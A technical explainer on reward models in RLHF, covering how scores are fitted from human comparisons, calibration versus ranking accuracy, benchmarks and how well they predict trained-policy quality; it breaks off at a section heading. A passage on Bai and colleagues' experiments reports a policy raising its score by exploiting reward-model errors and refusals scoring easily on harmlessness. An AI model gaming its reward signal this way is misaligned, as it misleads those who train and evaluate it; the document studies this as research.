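# Reward Model Calibration and the Failure to Separate Good Answers from Bad in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

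## How a reward model learns to score answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. People compare answers that the model has produced, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summarisation, then on general assistants, and it became widely known with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one of several training stages, used alongside reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. RLHF mostly handles style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

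Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. For a given prompt, the policy is a probability distribution over all the answers the model could write, and training shifts probability from some answers to others according to their scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Take a prompt that asks what a 40-euro coat costs after a 25 per cent reduction, and suppose that the policy produces four answers:

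- A: "30 euros, because a quarter of 40 is 10."
- B: "30 euros."
- C: "15 euros, because 40 minus 25 is 15."
- D: "That depends on the shop."

People then compare the answers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had paid labelers rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. The crowdworkers could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so their data contained no ties.

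People disagree about such choices. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. For the coat, nearly everyone will prefer B to C, but the choice between A and B is a matter of taste, because some readers want the reason and others want the number. Suppose 60 people in 100 choose A over B.

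The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns splits like this into numbers. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength and that a judge picks item A over item B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If r(A) is the logarithm of A's strength, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

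where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The r values are the scores. Only the difference between them, the score gap, enters the formula, and Ouyang and colleagues describe that difference as the log odds that a labeler will prefer one response to the other.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small change. Its builders remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer together. They then fit it by minimising, over all comparisons, the loss

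−ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)).

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person actually made.

| Score gap | Implied share who prefer the higher-scored answer | Loss if the person chose that answer | Loss if the person chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.405 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
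| 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Each comparison raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score. The size of the change is proportional to the probability that the reward model had given to the rejected answer being preferred. The change therefore has a weight of 0.1 if the model had given the preferred answer a 90% chance of being chosen, and 0.9 if it had given it a 10% chance.

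The comparisons of A and B push the gap in opposite directions, because 60 people prefer one answer and 40 prefer the other. The average loss is −0.6 ln σ(gap) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(gap)), which is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.6, at a gap of 0.405. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough model, the fitted gaps would therefore reproduce the share of people who prefer each answer. How closely real reward models do this has to be measured.

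Suppose fitting gives scores of 2.6 for A, 2.2 for B, 0 for C and −0.8 for D. (The numbers are invented, but consistent with the formula.) The gap between A and B implies a 60% preference for A, and the gap between B and C implies a 90% preference for B. The gap between A and C is the sum of the two, 2.6, which implies a 93% preference for A even if nobody compared A with C. This prediction rests on the model's assumption that gaps add, so the odds of 1.5 to 1 and 9 to 1 multiply to give 13.5 to 1.

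The assumption fails if most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, because no set of scores can express those preferences. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) separates two assumptions here. One is that a function that assigns numbers to outputs can represent a person's aims. The other is a particular guess, here Bradley-Terry, about how those hidden numbers produce the choices that researchers observe. Bradley-Terry allows for noisy judges, but it treats all disagreement as noise around one set of scores, whether it comes from carelessness or from two groups of people who want different things.

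### Why a lone score has no meaning

Add 100 to all four scores. A now has 102.6 and B has 102.2, and the gap is still 0.4:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B).

Every comparison in the training data is between answers to the same prompt, so the constant c cancels in every term of the loss, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to the coat question and subtracting 7 from the score of every answer to a request for a poem would leave the loss unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by such a function of the prompt, and proves that equivalent functions imply the same preferences.

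A score of 2.6 therefore means only that an answer is better than one scoring 2.2 for the same prompt, to the degree given in the table, not that the answer is good. A score of 2.6 on the coat question can't be compared with 1.9 on the poem, because the fitting doesn't tie the two prompts to a common zero. In practice, developers do set an overall zero. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores before reinforcement learning began so that answers written by their labelers averaged 0. This shift is the same for every prompt, so it leaves the offsets between prompts unchanged.

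### What the policy should do with the scores

The usual training objective has two parts:

average score of the policy's answers − β × KL(policy, starting policy).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's current probability to its probability before training. It is zero if the policy has not changed. The weight β controls how strongly the second term, called the KL penalty, discourages change. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

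This objective has an exact solution. Write π₀(y) for the starting probability of answer y. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average of r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from the policy π. Now define a new distribution

q(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting q turns the objective into −β × KL(π, q) + β ln Z. The second term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore q itself. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by exp(score/β) and rescaled.

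For the coat, pretend that the four answers are the only possible ones:

| Answer | Score | Starting probability | Optimum with β = 1 | Optimum with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 10% | 36.5% | 78.7% |
| B | 2.2 | 20% | 49.0% | 21.3% |
| C | 0 | 40% | 10.9% | under 0.001% |
| D | −0.8 | 30% | 3.7% | under 0.001% |

Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt doesn't change the policy here either, because it multiplies every term and Z by the same factor, exp(c/β). The gaps between scores do matter, since they change the odds between two answers by a factor of exp(gap/β). If labelers prefer A to B by 60-40, the gap multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5 when β is 1 and by about 7.6 when β is 0.2. At the lower β, a mild preference among labelers for explaining the arithmetic becomes a strong habit of explaining it.

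The scores come from a model of how people choose between two texts, but the reinforcement learning objective uses them as amounts of value, which nothing in the fitting justifies. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note that the function is fitted to compare behaviours but then used to train a policy, and warn that this mismatch can lead to worse policies. Bai and colleagues write that there is "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, and that they did so for simplicity and because earlier work had. They suspected that a harsher penalty for bad answers might work better.

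The penalty coefficient β also varies a lot between projects. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001. The divergence in their runs usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of score, and they thought it might be unnecessary. According to Lambert, many developers who adapted RLHF code to train reasoning models have switched the penalty off. With β at zero, the closed-form solution no longer describes the target, because the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer.

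### How training gets there

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, since it is a sum over every text the model could write. Developers approximate the solution instead. (Direct preference optimization, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids the sum by rearranging the formula so that the comparisons train the policy directly, without a separate reward model.)

Policy-gradient methods train the policy by trial. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected score for that prompt. The difference is called the advantage. If it is positive, the program changes the policy's parameters slightly to make the answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The size of the change is proportional to the advantage. A baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces the noise in the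 update without changing its average direction. One simple choice is the mean score of the other answers to the same prompt. For answer A that mean is 0.47, which gives an advantage of 2.13. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic work above, trains another network to predict the expected score and limits how far a single update can move the policy.

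Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops that extra network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, drew 64 answers to each question, subtracted the group's mean score from each score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. For the four coat answers, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 1.44, so the advantages are 1.11 for A, 0.84 for B, −0.70 for C and −1.25 for D. The paper argues that a group-relative measure suits reward models because they also learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so the advantages would be the same if all four scores were a tenth as large. If all the answers score the same, the standard deviation is zero and the division fails, so implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant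 to the denominator.

Best-of-N uses the scores without training the policy. The program draws N answers, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues mostly used N = 16 when they gathered data this way. On the coat question, the starting policy gives answer A 10% of the time, while best-of-4 returns it 34% of the time and best-of-16 returns it 81% of the time. Only the order of the scores matters, so changing their values without changing their order doesn't affect which answer is returned.

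Best-of-N is still a new policy, and the usual formula for its KL divergence from the old one is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.84 for N = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true figure can be quite different, and the coat example shows why. With only four possible answers, the exact divergence at N = 16 is 1.68. As N increases, the formula's value keeps growing, but the exact divergence can never exceed 2.30, the logarithm of ten, because the program eventually returns A every time.

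### Whose answers the data contain

Answers sampled from the current policy are on-policy data, while answers from other models, earlier versions of the policy or a fixed dataset are off-policy. PPO and GRPO count as on-policy methods because they train on fresh answers.

*DeepSeekMath* directly tests the difference on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One version trained on correct solutions sampled once from the initial model, and another trained on correct solutions sampled from the model as it changed. On two sets of mathematics problems, the two versions did about equally well at first, but the one with fresh samples later did clearly better. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the early results were similar because the current model still wrote much as the initial one did.

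The distinction applies to the reward model too, where it is easier to overlook. Its training data depends on which models wrote the answers that people compared. Most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons involved answers from before reinforcement learning, so by the end of training their reward model was scoring text from a policy that had supplied little of the reward model's data. Bai and colleagues tried to keep their data current by having crowdworkers compare answers from newly trained policies roughly every week, then training new reward models on the results. In a controlled experiment, they tested two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from the original model, and the other was an even mixture of comparisons from the original model, best-of-N sampling and the newly trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained using the mixture.

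### Five properties of a score

A reward model's score is meant to represent the true quality of an answer. Researchers cannot observe true quality directly, so in experiments they use a correctness check or a stronger "gold" reward model instead. A reward model can match true quality in some respects but not others.

A reward model can put answers in the right order, with A and B above C and D. Its ranking accuracy is the share of pairs it orders correctly. It can also be calibrated, meaning that when the gap between two scores implies a 90% preference, about 90% of people do prefer the higher-scored answer. Doubling all four coat scores would keep the ranking correct but make the model poorly calibrated, because it would predict a 69% preference for A over B instead of the actual 60%, and a nearly 99% preference for B over C instead of the actual 90%.

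This report uses reward variance to measure how far apart the scores lie. Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy is likely to give to one prompt. In the coat example, with the starting probabilities above, it is 1.62. Dividing every score by ten keeps the answers in the same order but reduces the variance to 0.016.

Equally good answers should get equal scores. If an answer about the coat only needs to give the right price, A and B are equally good, and the 0.4 gap between their scores comes from something other than the price. Specificity is the rate at which a reward model gives equally good answers the same score, within a stated tolerance.

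The last property, tail calibration, concerns only the highest-scoring answers. A reward model has it if true quality keeps rising with the score among those answers. Suppose that training leads the policy to a fifth answer, which gives the right price, adds compliments on the purchase and scores 3.5. The reward model would lack tail calibration here, because the higher score would not reflect higher quality. Few of the original comparisons would have involved an answer like this, so a good record on A to D is weak evidence of how the reward model will score it.

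## Ranking accuracy and calibration

A reward model can have either ranking accuracy or calibration without the other. Most published evaluations measure only ranking accuracy.

### Exact definitions

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, define ranking accuracy in a form that covers the main benchmarks. Each test example contains a prompt, one better answer and K worse ones. The reward model gets the example right if the better answer outscores all the others:

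accuracy = share of examples in which r(better answer) > the highest r among the worse answers.

With K = 1, ranking accuracy is the share of pairs ranked in the right order, and random scores would give 50%. With K = 3, they would give 25%. The inequality is strict, so a tie counts as a mistake. Changing the scores doesn't affect accuracy as long as their order stays the same.

Calibration depends on the values themselves. Take all the pairs whose score gap implies the same preference probability p. The reward model is calibrated if, for every p, the judgements on those pairs favour the answer in question a share p of the time:

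P(A preferred to B, given that σ(r(A) − r(B)) = p) = p.

(Whether a language model's confidence in its own answers is calibrated is a separate question.)

Suppose that three prompts have two answers each and that 100 people vote on each pair. The first answer gets 90 votes on one prompt, 75 on the next and 60 on the last. Three invented reward models score the same six answers:

| Reward model | Score gaps | Pairs in the majority's order | Calibration error | Brier score |
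|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well fitted | 2.2, 1.1, 0.405 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 51% on every pair | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 3 of 3 | 24 points | 0.245 |
| Zero gap on every pair | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

The second model ranks perfectly, but a reward gap of 0.04 implies that 51% of people prefer the first answer. On average 75% do, so the model's estimate is 24 percentage points too low.

The third model gives both answers in every pair the same score, which implies a 50% preference. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts every vote in both orders in its calibration tests, so a vote for A over B also counts as a vote against B over A. Counting the 300 votes this way gives 600 statements, of which exactly 300 are true. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though it can't tell the better answer from the worse one in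 any pair.

The last column gives the Brier score, which is one way to catch this. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the person chose that answer and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A perfectly calibrated model has zero calibration error, but its Brier score is usually above zero because people disagree.

A calibrated reward model can also make confident mistakes. Suppose its score gaps predict that 70% of people will prefer the higher-scored answer in each of 200 pairs. In 100 pairs everyone prefers that answer, and in the other 100 only 40% do. The average is 70%, so the model is calibrated on these pairs even though it ranks the two answers in the wrong order in 100 of them. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with weather forecasts. A forecast of a 30% chance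 of rain can be right on average while it rains on 20% of those days in one season and 40% in another. Ruling this out for a reward model would take many votes on every pair, but each comparison in Bai and colleagues' data came from a single crowdworker.

Disagreement also limits accuracy. The well-fitted model agrees with the majority on every pair but with only 225 of the 300 individual votes. On a test made of single votes, it would score 75%, and no reward model could do better.

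### How researchers measure calibration

Few comparisons have exactly the same score gap, so researchers group them into bins by the implied probability that a given answer is preferred. For each bin they compute the average implied probability and the actual share of judgements in which that answer was preferred. Plotting the actual share against the average probability gives a reliability curve, which follows the diagonal if the model is calibrated. Above 50%, a curve below the diagonal means the score gaps are too large (overconfidence), and a curve above it means they are too small (underconfidence).

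Expected calibration error reduces the curve to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (comparisons in the bin / all comparisons) × |actual share − average prediction|.

Take 1,000 invented comparisons in three bins:

| Comparisons | Average prediction | Actual share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 100 | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

The error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.2 points. Most of the weight falls on the small gaps, where this model does well. Weighting all bins equally gives 7.3 points. The weighting matters because training pushes the policy toward answers that score far above the rest, so most of what the policy writes may later fall in a bin that had few test comparisons.

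A low calibration error can also be uninformative. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of models that score reasoning step by step, warns that binned measures can give a good score to a predictor that has collapsed to a single output. If the predictor always returns the average success rate, all its predictions fall in one bin and the error is zero. The zero-gap model above is an example.

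If the gaps are consistently too large or too small, Platt scaling can correct them. It replaces σ(gap) with σ(a × gap + b) and fits a and b on held-out comparisons. When every pair appears in both orders, b should be zero, and a positive a then changes the implied probabilities without changing any ranking. For the 51% model, the best a is about 27. The implied probability is then 75% for every pair, and the calibration error falls to zero, but the model still does not distinguish the 90-10 pair from the 60-40 pair. Its Brier score falls to 0.19, still worse than the well-fitted model's 0.17.

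Because Platt scaling rescales the scores, a low error afterwards is little evidence that the raw scores, which reinforcement learning usually uses, are the right size. If every raw score is off by the same factor, the error is fairly harmless, because multiplying all the scores by a constant a has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty weight β by a. But changing β cannot correct scores that are too large on some prompts and too small on others.

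### What the measurements found

In an early measurement of calibration in 2022, Bai and colleagues held back 35% of their comparisons to get enough test data, then plotted accuracy against the score gap alongside the Bradley-Terry prediction. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the prediction very closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, meaning that crowdworkers preferred the higher-scored answer a little more often than the gap implied. The evidence is two plots with no numerical measure of calibration error, but it concerns raw scores and real human choices.

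In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without any comparisons. They had a language model judge how satisfied users seemed from their follow-up messages in chatbot conversations, which gave them about 186,000 answers labelled on a four-step scale. The reward model's score is the level of satisfaction it predicts, from 1 to 4. They tested it on the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers. After they fitted Platt scaling on half the data, the calibration error on the other half was 2.76%, against 8.81% for ArmoRM, an established reward model. Rankings were more reliable when the two answers' scores were further apart. Accuracy was 87% on pairs with a gap above 0.2, which were about half of the total, compared with 77 or 78% on all pairs.

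Bai and colleagues tested whether unadjusted score gaps predict how people's preferences split, while Peng and colleagues tested whether adjusted gaps predict how often the reward model picks the answer that the benchmark's builders marked as better. A reward model could therefore have an error of 2.76% on the second test and a large error on the first.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether scores are comparable across prompts, which Bradley-Terry training does not ensure. On 948 answers that users had received well or badly, their model's scores separated the two groups better than those of several conventional reward models. However, the labels came from the same kind of automatic sorting as its training data, which gave their model an advantage.

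Accuracy and calibration tend to improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both for three models on RewardBench, the oldest of the benchmarks described below. The least accurate model got 69.6% right with a calibration error of 26.7%, the next got 81.0% with 10.6%, and the best got 90.9% with 5.2%. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that always implies 95% confidence is off by 25 points if it is right 70% of the time, but by only 5 points if it is right 90% of the time.

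Thies and colleagues found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and accuracy across reward models on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. They converted each model's scores for four answers into probabilities that each was the best, then compared these with how often the top-scoring answer was correct. Calibration tracked accuracy most closely on safety and staying on topic, and least closely on mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is a weaker guide to correctness in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer entirely wrong.

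### The argument for trusting calibrated scores in training

Bai and colleagues measured calibration because they wanted to use the scores as rewards. Their argument has four premises:

1. On held-out comparisons, the score gap matches the share of crowdworkers who prefer the higher-scored answer.
2. The policy's answers resemble those comparisons, and their scores stay within the range that the calibration study covered.
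3. The policy achieves its score robustly, rather than by exploiting the reward model's errors.
4. The crowdworkers represent the people who will use the policy.

If all four hold, users will prefer the trained policy to a reference model at a predictable rate. For example, if the policy's answers score 1.1 higher than the reference model's on each prompt, about 75% of users should prefer them.

The plots support the first premise, at least on average over many pairs. The fourth premise depends on who the users are, and even Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with the crowdworkers. The second premise is the most likely to fail, because training is meant to raise scores and so pushes answers towards the top of the range, where there are the fewest comparisons to learn from or test on.

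Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained policies against one model while using the other only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy higher average scores than the independent one did, so some of the policy's gain in score came from errors specific to that reward model. The test probably understates the problem, because the two reward models learned from the same kind of data and may share errors that comparing their scores would not detect.

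The premise can also hold for one type of prompt and fail for another in the same run. On ordinary requests for help, the policy's scores stayed within the range of the comparison data. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the scores rose to the upper edge of that range. The researchers think this is because a simple refusal is easy to learn and is enough to score well on harmlessness.

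Answers can also differ from the training data in their content. In one example, people wrote two answers to a request to explain US presidential elections. One was an admission of ignorance, and the other was a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The reward models scored the second much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that such text was outside the training distribution because the training data contained only answers written by models.

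Their argument is therefore reasonable early in training but weakens as scores rise. When they introduce reinforcement learning, they acknowledge that the reward models become less calibrated at higher scores, so a higher reward need not mean a better answer. This was one reason they collected fresh comparisons every week.

### Calibration as a position among other answers

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use the word "calibration" in a different sense. For them, a score is calibrated if it equals the answer's within-prompt quantile, its position among the answers that the starting policy would give to the same prompt:

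quantile(y) = P(r(z) < r(y)) + ½ P(r(z) = r(y)), where z is a random answer from the starting policy.

For the coat question from the previous section, the quantiles are:

| Answer | Score | Starting probability | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "30 euros, because a quarter of 40 is 10." | 2.6 | 10% | 0.95 |
| B: "30 euros." | 2.2 | 20% | 0.80 |
| C: "15 euros, because 40 minus 25 is 15." | 0 | 40% | 0.50 |
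| D: "That depends on the shop." | −0.8 | 30% | 0.15 |

Answer B beats C and D, which make up 70% of the starting policy's answers. B itself makes up another 20%, and ties count as half, so its quantile is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80.

Balashankar and colleagues tested a reward model against this standard. They trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, picked 10 prompts at random, scored 100 answers to each, and plotted each answer's score against its rank. A calibrated model's points would lie on the diagonal, but on most prompts the points lay well away from it, by amounts that varied between prompts. Ten prompts are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and the result is a plot rather than a numerical measure of error.

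Bai and colleagues had found helpfulness reward models very well calibrated on data from the same source. The two findings are compatible because the tests differed. Bai and colleagues pooled pairs from many prompts and tested whether the gap between two answers' scores predicts the share of people who prefer one of them, whereas Balashankar and colleagues tested whether the scores for each prompt are evenly spread. Bradley-Terry training does not push scores toward an even spread. If most answers to a prompt are about equally good and one is terrible, a well-fitted model should give the terrible answer a much lower score and the others similar scores.

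In general, a reward model can't satisfy both standards. The coat scores fit human preferences exactly by construction: 60% for A over B and 90% for B over C. If the quantiles are used as scores instead, their gaps of 0.15 and 0.30 imply preferences of only 54% and 57%. Quantiles never differ by more than 1, so they can't imply a preference stronger than 73%.

The quantile removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores, and it does not change when the scores are transformed in a way that preserves their order. If no two answers tie, the starting policy's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. But the quantile discards the size of the differences between scores, so even when all the answers to a prompt are nearly equally good, their quantiles still run from 0 to 1.

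Balashankar and colleagues used the quantile as the reward in training. Before training, they drew 100 answers per prompt from the starting policy and scored them. During training, the reward for a new answer was the share of those 100 that it beat, with ties counting half, and PPO maximised this reward with the usual KL penalty. With 100 samples, the estimated quantiles for a prompt are all within 0.14 of the true ones at least 95% of the time. Any answer that beats all 100 samples gets a reward of 1, however much better it is.

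They compared policies by win rate, or how often a judge prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's. At a given KL divergence, their method won more often than three earlier methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as often on summarising Reddit posts. It performed much like GRPO but didn't need to generate extra answers during training.

The method can also prepare a policy for best-of-N by applying a further transformation, such as exp(10 × quantile), that gives extra weight to the highest quantiles. This raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarisation over the best competing method. A transformation that gives extra weight to the lowest quantiles improved harmlessness results by up to 5% when evaluation used the policy's worst answer out of several, the one an attacker might pick.

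These results have two limitations. The method optimises almost the same quantity that the comparison measures, because the average quantile of a policy's answers is, by definition, its win rate over the starting policy according to the reward model. The judge was also a larger reward model rather than people, and its choices matched human preferences on 76 to 78% of comparisons.

### What the benchmarks count

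*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first toolkit and public leaderboard for reward models. Each example pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, and ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. Strong models soon came close to the maximum.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In five of its six subject areas (factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The sixth area, Ties, has questions with several correct answers and its own scoring rule. The final score is the unweighted average of the six area scores.

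In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), whose two parts measure how well a reward model agrees with human choices and whether it favours answers confirmed as correct. They computed 12 measures in 12 subject areas. To find out which measures matter, they also trained language models with different reward models and had people on a public platform compare the resulting models.

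| Benchmark | What counts as correct | Highest score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chosen answer outscores the rejected one | 95.1% | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B |
| RewardBench 2 | Right answer outscores three wrong ones (except Ties) | 84.1% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
| PPE, human preference | Agreement with a person's choice | 64.6% | Athene-RM-8B |
| PPE, correctness | Best-of-N selection of correct answers | 65.6% | WildReward-8B |

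The RewardBench 2 figure is the highest in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results. The others are the highest among ten models that Peng and colleagues compared in 2026.

A high score on one benchmark does not guarantee a high score on another. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1% on RewardBench but 76.5% on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions matched less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, and suggest that developers may have tuned their models to the first version. Average scores can also hide large differences between skills. The top model on RewardBench 2 scored 98.4% for staying on topic but 66.3% for following precise instructions. It scored 77.6% in mathematics, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, scored 89.8%.

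Individual choices are noisy, so even an ideal reward model would fall well short of 100% on human preferences, and the lower figures there are not as poor as they look. None of the headline scores measures calibration, so a reward model that scored the better answer only 0.04 above the worse one in every pair could top the first leaderboard.

### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy

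For best-of-N, a reward model's accuracy is a good guide to its performance. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to pick one. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the results. This makes sense because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, and all the answers come from an untrained policy.

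The results were different for reinforcement learning, where the same researchers trained a policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Reward models with very low scores on RewardBench 2 produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good ones, with averages close to the 60.3 that direct preference optimization had achieved with the same data. Some of the most accurate reward models produced poor policies. These reward models had started from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. The researchers recommend applying a leading reward model's training recipe to one's own base model, rather than downloading the reward model itself.

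Shang and colleagues found an even weaker link. They trained four small language models against 13 reward models each and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality. The rank correlation between accuracy and the improvement in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted improvement less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

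Part of their explanation is that training usually makes answers that score below the policy's average less likely, so misranking them hardly matters. They tried a version of accuracy that ignores a misranking when all the worse answers score below that average. This version usually predicted improvement better, but still not well. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to reward variance, another property that accuracy does not measure.

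How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality depends heavily on the test used. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes GRPO training with 17 reward models on multilingual prompts. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' quality, while accuracy on a cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%. For reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, *R-Align* (2026) found that verdict accuracy alone was a weak predictor. A measure that also checks the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one benchmark.

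Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that too much accuracy can do harm. They trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to answer ambiguous factual questions at length. They made reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, stopped their training at different points to get a range of accuracies, and used each in PPO. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. The researchers attribute this to overfitting by the most accurate ones.

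The experiment only weakly supports the claim that lower accuracy is better. The most accurate reward models scored 69% on relevance, 77% on factuality and 70% on completeness. The reward models that judged the finished policies were meant to reveal those models' flaws, but were barely more accurate, at 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. Accuracy also rose the longer a reward model was trained, and longer training may have changed the size and spread of its scores too. The successful reward models shared no clear pattern, since their scores varied more than those of the most accurate models on relevance and completeness but less on factuality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single dataset and a single type of reward model. Their results are still consistent with the other evidence that accuracy is not enough.

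A reward model that scores higher on RewardBench can still produce a weaker policy. ArmoRM scored 90.4% on RewardBench, against 83.6% and 86.0% for the two sizes of WildReward. When Peng and colleagues used each to choose training pairs for the same policy, the policy's average on six tests rose from 58.1 to 60.4 with ArmoRM and to 62.6 with WildReward. This matched the ranking on the harder benchmarks, including both parts of PPE, where WildReward had scored higher.

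Two reward models can be about equally good at choosing the best answer and still differ in how well they work for training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that estimate the probability that a coding agent has fixed a bug. Using them to choose the best of several attempts raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points with the first model and 4.5 with the second. In reinforcement learning, the agent improved steadily with the first model, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

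The two reward models also differed in calibration and in how well they separated successes from failures. The first had about a third of the second's calibration error. Across all attempts, the probability that a random success outscored a random failure was 0.095 higher for the first model. The second often gave successful attempts low scores and failed ones high scores, so their scores overlapped. Because the models differed in both calibration and separation, the comparison can't show which of the two caused the collapse.

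## Why scores bunch together, stretch or shift between prompts

The spread of a reward model's scores depends on the quality of the answers, how much the raters agreed, which pairs they compared, how long training ran, and whether the score is a decimal or a mark out of ten. Scores can bunch together (compression), so that answers of different quality get nearly the same score. They can stretch, so that the gaps between them imply far more agreement than people show. They can also shift, so that all the scores for one prompt are well above or below those for another.

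### Disagreement among raters

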